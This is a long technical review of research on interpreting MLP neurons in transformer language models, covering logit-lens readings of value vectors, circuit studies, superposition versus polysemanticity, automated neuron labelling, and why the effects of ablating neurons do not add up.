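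The values that favoured one token most strongly matched the next token more often. Of the 100 with the highest top probabilities, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 matched the next token in at least one of their neuron's 50 top texts. A neuron in layer 15 that favoured "part" matched 92% of its top texts, including one that ended "owing in large part". Another that favoured "jail" matched only 4%. The poor results in the lower layers may partly reflect the logit lens, which relies on every layer writing in the same space as the final layer.

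Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked an easier question, which was whether the tokens that a value favours have anything in common. If e_w is the unembedding vector of token w and a_i is the neuron's activation, the neuron changes w's logit by

e_w·(a_i·v_i) = a_i·(e_w·v_i)

If we leave out layer normalisation, the factor in brackets on the right does not depend on the input. Each neuron therefore has one fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary, and its activation determines only how strongly that ranking counts.

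Annotators read the top 30 tokens of 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2 Small, looking for patterns that at least four tokens shared. The table gives the percentage of top tokens that fitted a pattern:

| Vectors | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole layers | 19.7% | 11.8% |

One value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another "which", "whose" and "whom". The figures for values and whole layers leave out patterns made up of punctuation and very common words. With those included, whole layers reach 39.4% and 46%, but such patterns are little help in understanding a layer's function. The work was also slow, taking 8.5 minutes per value on average, so one person would need about 5,200 hours for all the neurons in GPT-2 Small.

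The labels were useful for changing the model's behaviour. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons whose values favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at a constant high level. On prompts that tend to produce abusive text, the share of toxic continuations from GPT-2 fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. This is causal evidence that the labels describe what these neurons write, but the intervention did not require knowing when the neurons are normally active.

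Reading keys and values separately can also miss how they relate. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the directions of each neuron's input and output weights in 12 models. In early-middle layers, they found mainly "enrichment" neurons, which detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it. Later layers tended more towards "depletion" neurons, which remove some of the direction they detect. A researcher can tell whether a neuron enriches or depletes a direction from the weights alone, without knowing what the direction represents.

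### Finding out what activates a neuron

The vocabulary is a natural dictionary for interpreting values, at least in the upper layers, but not for interpreting keys. A key reads a residual stream vector that mixes the current token with whatever the attention heads and earlier MLP layers have added. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) consider this mixture the main obstacle to understanding MLP layers, and they remove it by changing the architecture. In their models, which have up to a billion parameters, every MLP layer reads only the embedding of the current token. Every possible input then corresponds to a token in the vocabulary, and tokens of a similar kind, such as personal names or places, activate similar sets of neurons.

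However, this kind of MLP layer cannot respond to context. To bring performance close to that of a normal transformer, Jaiswal and colleagues had to make a second version in which part of each MLP layer again reads the residual stream. The mixed input that makes keys hard to interpret evidently also contributes to the model's performance.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, kept the ordinary architecture and tried to explain neurons through the attention heads that activate them. They worked with "next-token neurons", whose output weights align closely with a single token's embedding, and took 40 from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each neuron, they collected the 20 texts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They then calculated

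head attribution = h·k_i

where h is the output of an earlier head. The larger this number, the more the head pushes the neuron towards activity. They counted a head as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

Some heads were active on only some of a neuron's top texts, and those texts often differed meaningfully from the rest. For a neuron that predicts "as", one head was active on phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not on "such as" or "so long as". A neuron that predicts "number" received input from one head in "peaked at number one" and from another in "passport number". So the heads add some information about context to the neuron's label, which only names the predicted word.

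To do this at scale, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain each head's activity and then use the explanation to predict whether the head would be active on ten new texts. The score was the average of GPT-4's accuracy on its positive predictions and its accuracy on its negative predictions. The mean score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so the examples above are much better than the typical explanation. GPT-4 also failed to recognise heads that responded to a repeated phrase. Ablating a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head was active, as the explanations implied. The drops were small, perhaps because other heads compensated.

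These neurons should be among the easiest to explain, since each promotes one recognisable word. The attribution score also covers only attention heads, although a neuron's input includes the outputs of earlier MLP layers. If those layers contribute much of the neuron's activation, this method would leave the key mostly unexplained.

### Why labels for neurons do not give a label for the layer

Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would still have trouble saying what the layer does. In their first study, Geva and colleagues ran the Wikipedia model on 4,000 texts from outside its training data and found that 10 to 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text, or roughly 400 to 2,000 at once. In every layer, the layer's top token matched none of its neurons' top tokens in at least 68% of cases.

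Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and 2 to that of "London", while another adds 3 to "Berlin" and 2 to "London". If each neuron is labelled with the token it raises most, the labels are "Paris" and "Berlin", but together the neurons raise "London" most, by 4. This result could be reproduced exactly from each neuron's complete list of logit changes, but a label keeps only the top of that list. The layer's output can depend on entries much further down, summed over hundreds of neurons in proportions that change with every text.

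The exceptions were mostly easy predictions. When at least one neuron shared the layer's top token, that token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the text had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very frequent patterns. The layers combine in a similar way. When an MLP layer changed the top token in the residual stream, the new token was rarely the layer's own top token. More often it was a compromise that had ranked first in neither the layer's output nor the earlier residual stream.

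The 2022 results also support this, since whole-layer outputs were less readable than single values. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that values may take on new meanings in combination, but they defend studying values one at a time, partly because the number of possible combinations is exponential.

### Whole layers in a multiple-choice circuit

Circuit studies often treat the whole layer as one unit instead. This is more workable than the figures for whole-layer outputs suggest, because each study covers a narrow task and researchers need to follow only a few tokens. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 blocks of 64 heads each, answers multiple-choice questions. They needed to follow only four tokens, the letters A to D. They applied the logit lens to each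 component's output and measured how much it raised the correct letter's logit above the average of the four.

Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Transferring the activity of all 45 from one question to another also transferred most of the model's ability to give the right letter. Most of the 13 MLP layers contributed strongly only when the correct answer was one or two particular letters, and had little effect or even a harmful one when it was another.

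"Specialises in B" is ambiguous even as a description of a layer's output. A layer that raised B by the same amount on every question would help when B was correct and slightly hurt when it was not, because the measure is relative to the other letters. A layer that detects when B is right would produce much the same pattern. Lieberum and colleagues warn that treating an MLP layer as one unit hides which and how many neurons are active, and what each contributes. They recommend that future studies use neurons or groups of neurons, but did not do so themselves.

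They analysed the heads in much more detail. They sorted the 32 heads into four groups by attention pattern and focused on the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right answer's letter. The queries and keys that select this letter could be reduced to three dimensions with no loss of performance. These dimensions seemed to represent something like "the nth item in a list". To test this, they replaced A to D with random letters, and the reduced heads still recovered between a third and a half of the loss. The description is therefore only partly right, but it was precise enough to write as a few lines of pseudocode and to test on new prompts.

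These heads depend on MLP layers. To attend to the letter B, a head needs information at that position identifying the letter, and MLP layers supply most of it, mainly after block 15. Lieberum and colleagues could say little more because the contributions came from many layers and differed from head to head. Later studies followed up on the heads. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traced the promotion of answer choices to specific heads in several models, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes further work on the idea that models keep track of an answer's place in the list.

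### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, did look inside one of the MLP layers in their circuit. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. Their measure was the total probability of the two-digit numbers above the start year minus that of the rest:

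probability difference = Σ_{y>s} p_y − Σ_{y≤s} p_y

where s is the last two digits of the start year. The model averaged 81.7%.

They found the circuit by path patching, replacing activations with those from sentences whose start year ended in 01. The largest direct effects came from MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1, which promotes the next member of a number sequence. Tracing backward from the MLPs led to six more heads. When the circuit received the original sentence and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the probability difference was still 72.7%. Swapping the two inputs gave −36.6%.

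The heads were again easy to describe. They attend to the start year, and the logit lens shows that their output raises the logit of that same number. The MLP layers have roles too:

| Layer | Years it favours | Loss from patching its direct effect | Loss from patching its indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | The start year itself | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Those after the start year | 28% | 32% |
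| MLP 10 | Those after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Roughly the next 50 | Not given | None possible |

MLP 8 has most of its effect through the later MLP layers, and MLP 11 depends mainly on the three MLP layers before it. An analysis of attention heads alone would miss these connections.

Hanna and colleagues then asked how the layers make the comparison. The vectors entering the layers were ordered by year, but ablating the dimensions that held this order changed performance very little. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output only lowered the probability difference to 64.7%.

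They next patched the direct effect of each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons separately. Most made almost no difference. The most important ones raised some years and lowered others, but none of them computed greater-than. None could have done so alone, because each neuron's ranking of the years is fixed, while the correct ranking changes with the start year. The layer should favour years from 33 onward when the start year is 1732, and from 61 onward when it is 1760.

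Several neurons together can move this boundary, because their rankings differ and each start year activates them in different proportions. One neuron's contribution is a rank-one matrix of start years by end years, while an exact step at every start year requires a rank close to the number of years. When Hanna and colleagues added the effects of the ten most important neurons, they got a rough greater-than, and including more neurons made the boundary sharper. This explains why the function needs many neurons, but not why each neuron has the activation it does for a given year. Researchers later investigated that question with transcoders.

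MLPs 9 and 10 verifiably favour the years after the start year, but that description would fit both a layer that compares two numbers and one that has memorised which years follow each start year. Hanna and colleagues could not settle which the model does and suspect something in between. The circuit also works for price ranges, so it is not specific to wars or years. When the prompt gives 17YY as the year something ended and leaves the start year to be filled in, GPT-2 uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model relies on other components and repeats YY. Predicting these failures would require knowing what in the text activates the layers' neurons, and the label only describes what the layers write in the original task.

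## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Hanna and colleagues could describe what single neurons in GPT-2 do to a list of years because their prompts varied in little besides the years. On general text, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no apparent connection. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They found such neurons especially common in transformer language models and considered them the underlying reason MLP layers were so hard to understand.

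Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Other causes are possible and call for different remedies, though people often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. Researchers need a different unit of analysis if a neuron really does serve several unrelated features, but they need a better description of the neuron if the things it responds to have something in common that nobody has noticed.

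Researchers had good reason to expect each MLP neuron to respond to a single feature. Leaving aside layer normalisation, they could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with the same outputs, so no set of axes there is special. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. The neurons are therefore special axes, which creates some pressure during training to align features with them.

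According to the superposition hypothesis, the incentive to represent more features can be stronger. A layer with n neurons has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If most features are absent from most texts, a model can assign features to these nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference when several occur together.

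### Six features on four neurons

Suppose that a layer has four neurons and needs to represent six features, A to F. There are exactly six ways to choose two neurons from four, so each feature can have its own pair:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

A feature that is present adds 1 to the activation of both its neurons. A later component can test for a feature by adding up the activations of its pair:

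score(A) = a_1 + a_2

If A is the only feature present, its score is 2. B scores 0, and the other four features, which each share one neuron with A, score 1. A threshold of 1.5 separates A from the rest, and the same threshold works for each of the other features. Four neurons can therefore represent six features without error as long as only one feature is present at a time.

If A and B are both present, all four neurons have an activation of 1. Every pair of activations then adds up to 2, so all six features appear to be present. No other test of these activations could tell which features are present, because C and D together produce the same four activations, and so do E and F.

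Errors also occur when two features that share a neuron are active together. A and C together give activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0. A and C each score 3, but E and F each score 2 and wrongly pass the threshold. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would fix this case but make the test miss every feature that occurs alone.

The harm superposition does depends on how often features occur together. If each of the six features is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.15% of texts. If each is present in 20%, this rises to 34%. Superposition therefore works well only for rare features, but a language model has many of them.

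Neuron 1 is hard to analyze functionally because it is active for A, C and E. A label that names only one of them is wrong about the other two. A label that lists all three correctly describes when the neuron is active, but we can't use it to determine which feature is present in a given text, since that depends on the other neurons. And if A activates neuron 1 more strongly than C and E do, the top-activating examples will all contain A, so a researcher will give the neuron a simple label that is mostly wrong.

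*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) developed the hypothesis by training small networks on artificial features. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare. This shows that training can produce superposition, but it is harder to establish whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in language models.

### An activation function meant to keep features apart

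Elhage and colleagues approached the question by trying to train models with less superposition. They replaced σ with a function that they called a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

The softmax weights sum to one across the layer's neurons, so the most active neurons suppress the others. For example, the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, but one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should make training more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

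With this change alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a model that can't share neurons between features can represent fewer of them. Adding a layer normalisation step after the SoLU restored performance at every size tested, up to 50 billion parameters.

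The researchers then compared neurons from these models with neurons from ordinary ones, taking 60 of each kind at each of five model sizes. An evaluator, who wasn't told which kind each neuron was, spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. The evaluator marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons from the ordinary models were interpretable, compared with about 60% from the new ones. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the difference was smaller there, but suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler ideas that take longer to recognise.

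Some neurons in the SoLU models were very specific. Three early neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. Another neuron was active on numbers only when they were counts of people. In a one-layer model, a neuron that responded to base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) also raised the logits of the random-looking tokens that occur in such text.

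The improvement may be partly an illusion. Layer normalisation rescales a vector according to its own spread, so it can enlarge patterns that SoLU has shrunk. Later components can then use these patterns, even though they are barely visible in the activations researchers examined, which came before this step. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and empirical evidence that their models hid features this way. If so, SoLU made each neuron's most prominent feature easier to see but the remaining features harder to find.

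They also lost confidence in their measure after publication. Top-activating examples show whether a neuron has a single meaning when it is strongly active, but that turned out to be a poor guide to its general behaviour. There were already signs of this in the original experiment. The evaluator least willing to ignore weak activations accepted about 20% of the neurons from ordinary models, while the other two accepted about 40%.

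### Descriptions written by language models

People can't read hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one, so researchers turned to language models, which can also be misled by a problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues had already identified. They found that the apparent meaning of a direction in BERT changed with the dataset, and they observed the same illusion in single neurons. They attributed it partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible sentences. A neuron can seem to have one meaning because its other meanings don't occur in the sample.

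Bills and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a human rater scored the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

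A neuron can fail GPT-4's test because it is polysemantic, because GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation, or because GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good one. The 1.7% is therefore better evidence about the whole procedure than about the neurons.

Even a high score did not guarantee a good explanation. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on the texts its OpenAI explanation covered and inactive on others, and whether intervening on the neuron affected the model's behaviour as the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, cite these errors when they warn that their own automatic labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

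In 2024 the research organisation Transluce trained language models to describe neurons, and published descriptions for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These descriptions cover what activates a neuron, not what it writes to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of how much this can leave out. One neuron in block 28 is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John". Transluce's description doesn't mention the name.

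Shone and Dunlap then sampled cases and looked at what neurons contributed to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is evidence against the kind of superposition in the four-neuron example, where neuron 1 would help signal three unrelated features whenever it was active. The result depends on how well researchers can interpret a neuron's output vector, but it does show that earlier studies exaggerated polysemanticity by looking only at inputs.

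### Neurons with one identifiable role

Several studies have found individual neurons with clear roles, even in models whose neurons are mostly hard to label. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons with sparse probing. They trained simple classifiers to detect a feature of the text from the activations of a few neurons, and varied the number of neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect the feature, it may be dedicated to it; otherwise, the feature may be spread over several neurons.

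"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" covers more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features through combinations of polysemantic neurons, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties of the context. The evidence for superposition in early layers is fairly direct, since the combinations identified features that their individual neurons did not. The evidence for dedicated neurons is weaker, because a neuron that detects one feature very well may also respond to others that nobody tested.

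Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Without needing a list of features, they searched for neurons that were active on the same inputs in all five. Between 1 and 5% of neurons had such counterparts, and most of these "universal" neurons had clear interpretations. If models grouped features arbitrarily, independently trained models should rarely arrive at the same neuron. The method reveals little about the other 95% or more, which may be polysemantic or may divide the same concepts differently in each model.

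Other neurons have a clear role that the usual readouts miss. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which regulate how confident the model is in its prediction. An entropy neuron has unusually large output weights but writes mainly in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, so it raises no particular token and the logit lens produces a meaningless list. The neuron makes the residual stream vector longer, which causes the final layer normalisation to scale everything down. This brings the logits closer together and makes the model less certain. A researcher who used only top-activating examples and the logit lens could easily call such a neuron uninterpretable. The same study also examined neurons that move the prediction towards or away from the general frequency of each token.

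Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tried to describe every neuron in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Of the 3,072 neurons, 27 received names and roles. Seven of them, the "consensus" neurons, are active on most tokens and each follow a different property of the text. The other 20 belong to what Balogh calls an exception handler, which comes into play on about 11% of tokens, mostly where the next word is hard to predict:

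| Group | Neurons | Role | Change in perplexity when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Push the prediction towards "the", "in", "and" and similar words | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Respond to boundaries between clauses and paragraphs | −0.3% |
| All 20 | 20 | | +2.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a positive number means that removing the neurons made its predictions worse. The number of active consensus neurons also predicted whether the layer was useful. The layer raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average when none of the seven were active, and lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were.

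This is probably the most complete neuron-level account of a single MLP layer, and it covers less than 1% of the layer's neurons. Balogh describes the other 3,040 or so as entangled. The named neurons mostly adjust a prediction the model has already formed, and removing the 20 in the exception handler does little harm. No earlier layer had a comparable structure.

The roles also depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. The neuron that best indicates an exception exceeds Balogh's general threshold on 71% of tokens, but only its strong activations, on 11% of tokens, fit that description. Switching off this neuron changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, so Balogh calls the account diagnostic rather than causal, meaning that the neuron indicates the layer's state but doesn't control it.

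### Explanations other than superposition

Features might fail to line up with neurons even when there are enough neurons for all of them. For example, one neuron could represent the sum of two features and another their difference. Both neurons would be polysemantic, but a rotation would recover the features exactly. In the example with six features and four neurons, no rotation could do so.

Neurons may also become polysemantic by chance. *Incidental Polysemanticity* distinguishes this from the "necessary" polysemanticity of a model with too few neurons to represent each feature separately. Random starting weights can make one neuron slightly responsive to two unrelated features, and training may then strengthen both responses even when other neurons are free. If this were the main cause, a larger model's neurons would not necessarily be less polysemantic.

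Elhage and colleagues (2022) could not rule out that a neuron responding to both a cat's paw and the front of a car detects some deep similarity between them, but they thought it simpler to assume that the network had put unrelated things together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the similarity is often real. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project that described GPT-2's neurons and had helped introduce the idea of superposition.

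The essay returns to the field's best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014. Cammarata now describes it as detecting a V shape. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that the essay was later revised to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The description fits these responses too, so it is more than a phrase that happens to cover both cats and cars.

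Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron began with the letters "iy", came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only the first and last of these would think them unrelated. In *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, thezvi quotes another of its examples, a neuron that responds to "pr", to certain encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali both led back to "pr".

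Experiments on image models provide better evidence than such examples, because the two accounts lead to different predictions about small networks. With fewer neurons, each neuron should respond to more unrelated things if superposition is the cause, but to broader categories if generalisation is. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds. Elhage and colleagues had noticed something similar in language models. A neuron for hexadecimal characters in a small model corresponded to several neurons in a larger one, each for a specific character.

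Cammarata also found that the original InceptionV1 had an ordinary design problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but with later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. This is a strong result for image classifiers, but a language model has to distinguish far more things and might run short of neurons where an image classifier does not.

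### How clean the neurons of language models are

For language models, the essay relies mostly on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a gated neuron's activation, positive or negative. Counting poles separately is reasonable, because the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. But a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative then counts as two poles with one main job each.

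The contrast with the 1.7% from 2023 attracted most of the attention, although the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions. A better comparison uses the same model. Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives the result as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons with one main meaning. The figures in the literature follow the criterion at least as much as the model:

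| Study | Model | What counts as interpretable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's explanation captures over half of the variation in activity | 1.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | An annotator finds a clear pattern in ten top texts | 28% |
| Elhage and colleagues | Ordinary transformers with up to 40 layers | One rule explains 80% of the strongest activations | About 35% |
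| Cammarata, in Hindustan Times | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | One main job for each sign of the activation | About 90% |

Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doesn't think the work changes the overall picture much. He also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete account.

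The main weakness of the generalisation account is that almost any two things are related in some way. A person who expects a link between "iy" and "do it yourself" will find one, and might also find one between two randomly chosen topics. The fair test would be to ask judges to connect the things that activate a real neuron, and to do the same for a random direction, without telling them which is which. Such controls matter because Ye and colleagues found that neurons with random weights were almost as easy to predict from a description as real ones.

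In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by defining a neuron's role through its effects. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" on that basis. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Because the two words share an ending, readers might disagree about whether the neuron has two unrelated meanings or one meaning with an offshoot. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

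They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- Given a description, a second model could tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
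- Using the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most informative. It uses the description to predict how active the neuron is at each token and measures the result by the effect on the model, which is close to what Huang and colleagues asked for in 2023. The 95% figure is less impressive, because random text is easy to reject. The description "Colorado" would pass whether or not the neuron also responds to Utah. All three tests favour strong activations, which are easier to describe than weak ones.

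The neurons may also look more selective than they are because of the choice of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP layers. A neuron in one of these layers receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so it can look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested this in two other mixture-of-experts models by sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai warns that the result may not carry over to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

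Even if Cammarata is right, a single short label will not always be enough. The neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" still needs a description that covers both, and anyone who finds it active has to work out which one the text contains. But the list of meanings would be short, and knowing one meaning would help to find the others, which it would not do under superposition.

A compromise between the two accounts is that superposition exists, but mainly outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream and keep them apart in the MLP layers. One reason is that superposition in both places would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another is that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, since every neuron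 and head writes to it. Linsefors also points out that when one method was used to split a model's weights into separate working parts, the MLP layers had fewer active parts than neurons.

Strong activations may look much cleaner than weak ones because many features share the residual stream and partly overlap. A neuron's input weights define one direction in the stream, and other features that lie partly along this direction will activate the neuron slightly, even if its function has nothing to do with them. If so, top-activating examples would show the neuron's real role, while a measure that includes every weak activation would make the same neuron look polysemantic.

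## Why the effects of neurons do not add up

Even a neuron with one clear meaning may have no fixed effect on a model's behaviour. The outputs of the neurons in one MLP layer add up, but later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, so the effect of one neuron's output depends on the outputs of other neurons. A researcher who ablates components one at a time measures each effect with all the others in place, and these separate effects may not add up to the effect of removing all the components together.

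### Two inputs to one neuron

Take a neuron with two inputs, a and b, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). They could be two features of the text or the outputs of two earlier neurons. If f(a,b) is the neuron's contribution to the output, the interaction contrast is

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The contrast is zero when each input has the same effect whether or not the other is present, as in any linear function. Researchers studying how models recall facts have used this contrast to measure how neurons combine an athlete's first and last names.

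Nonlinear functions can push the contrast either way. The two examples below use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

| | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs present | 1 | 1 |
| Only one present | 0 | 1 |
| Neither present | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction contrast | 1 | −1 |
| Loss from removing a plus loss from removing b | 2 | 0 |
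| Loss from removing both together | 1 | 1 |

ReLU(a + b − 1) needs both inputs, as a detector for "New York" needs both words. Removing either one costs the whole output, so the separate losses sum to twice the total. 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) needs only one of its inputs. Removing either costs nothing, and removing both costs everything. In general,

loss(a) + loss(b) = loss(both) + I

so the contrast is exactly the error that a researcher makes by adding up separate ablations.

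When a neuron needs both inputs, the percentages from single ablations can sum to 200%, so they can't be treated as shares of the credit. Redundant inputs cause more trouble, because a study that ablates each input separately and discards those with no effect will discard both, and the resulting circuit will fail. A search that removes inputs one after another will keep whichever it tests last, so the circuit depends on the order of the search. Wang and colleagues may have met this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 Small, which still worked with any one MLP layer after the first ablated, but not with all of them ablated together.

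Restoring components one at a time has the opposite weakness. If a researcher removes both inputs and then restores one, the neuron that needs both does nothing, while the neuron that needs only one recovers completely. Lan and Barez used restoration to find two number-related neurons in GPT-2 Small, so they could have missed neurons that work only in combination.

Testing neurons in pairs would be enough for the two examples, but one MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 4.7 million pairs. The result for a pair can also change with the rest of the input. Suppose the first neuron has a third input, c, and computes ReLU(a + b + c − 1). When c is present, this equals a + b, so a and b no longer interact.

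### Gradients and gates

Running thousands of ablations is slow, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the results. The gradient for a neuron is the slope of the model's output with respect to the neuron's activation. Multiplying this slope by the activation estimates how much the output would fall if the neuron were removed. One backward pass gives the slopes for all neurons. But a slope describes only the effect of very small changes, and ablating a neuron usually changes its activation by a large amount.

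When both inputs are present, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is saturated. Both slopes are zero, so gradients give each input a score of zero, although together the inputs produce the entire output. The slopes are also zero when a neuron is off. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, ReLU(a + b − 1) is off, yet raising a by 0.2 would switch it on. Just above the threshold, gradients can exaggerate an input's effect. If a neuron's total input is 0.1, its output can fall by at most 0.1, but if one input contributes 1 to that total, the gradient predicts a fall of 1. Smoother activation functions such as GPT-2's round off the corner in ReLU but have the same flat regions.

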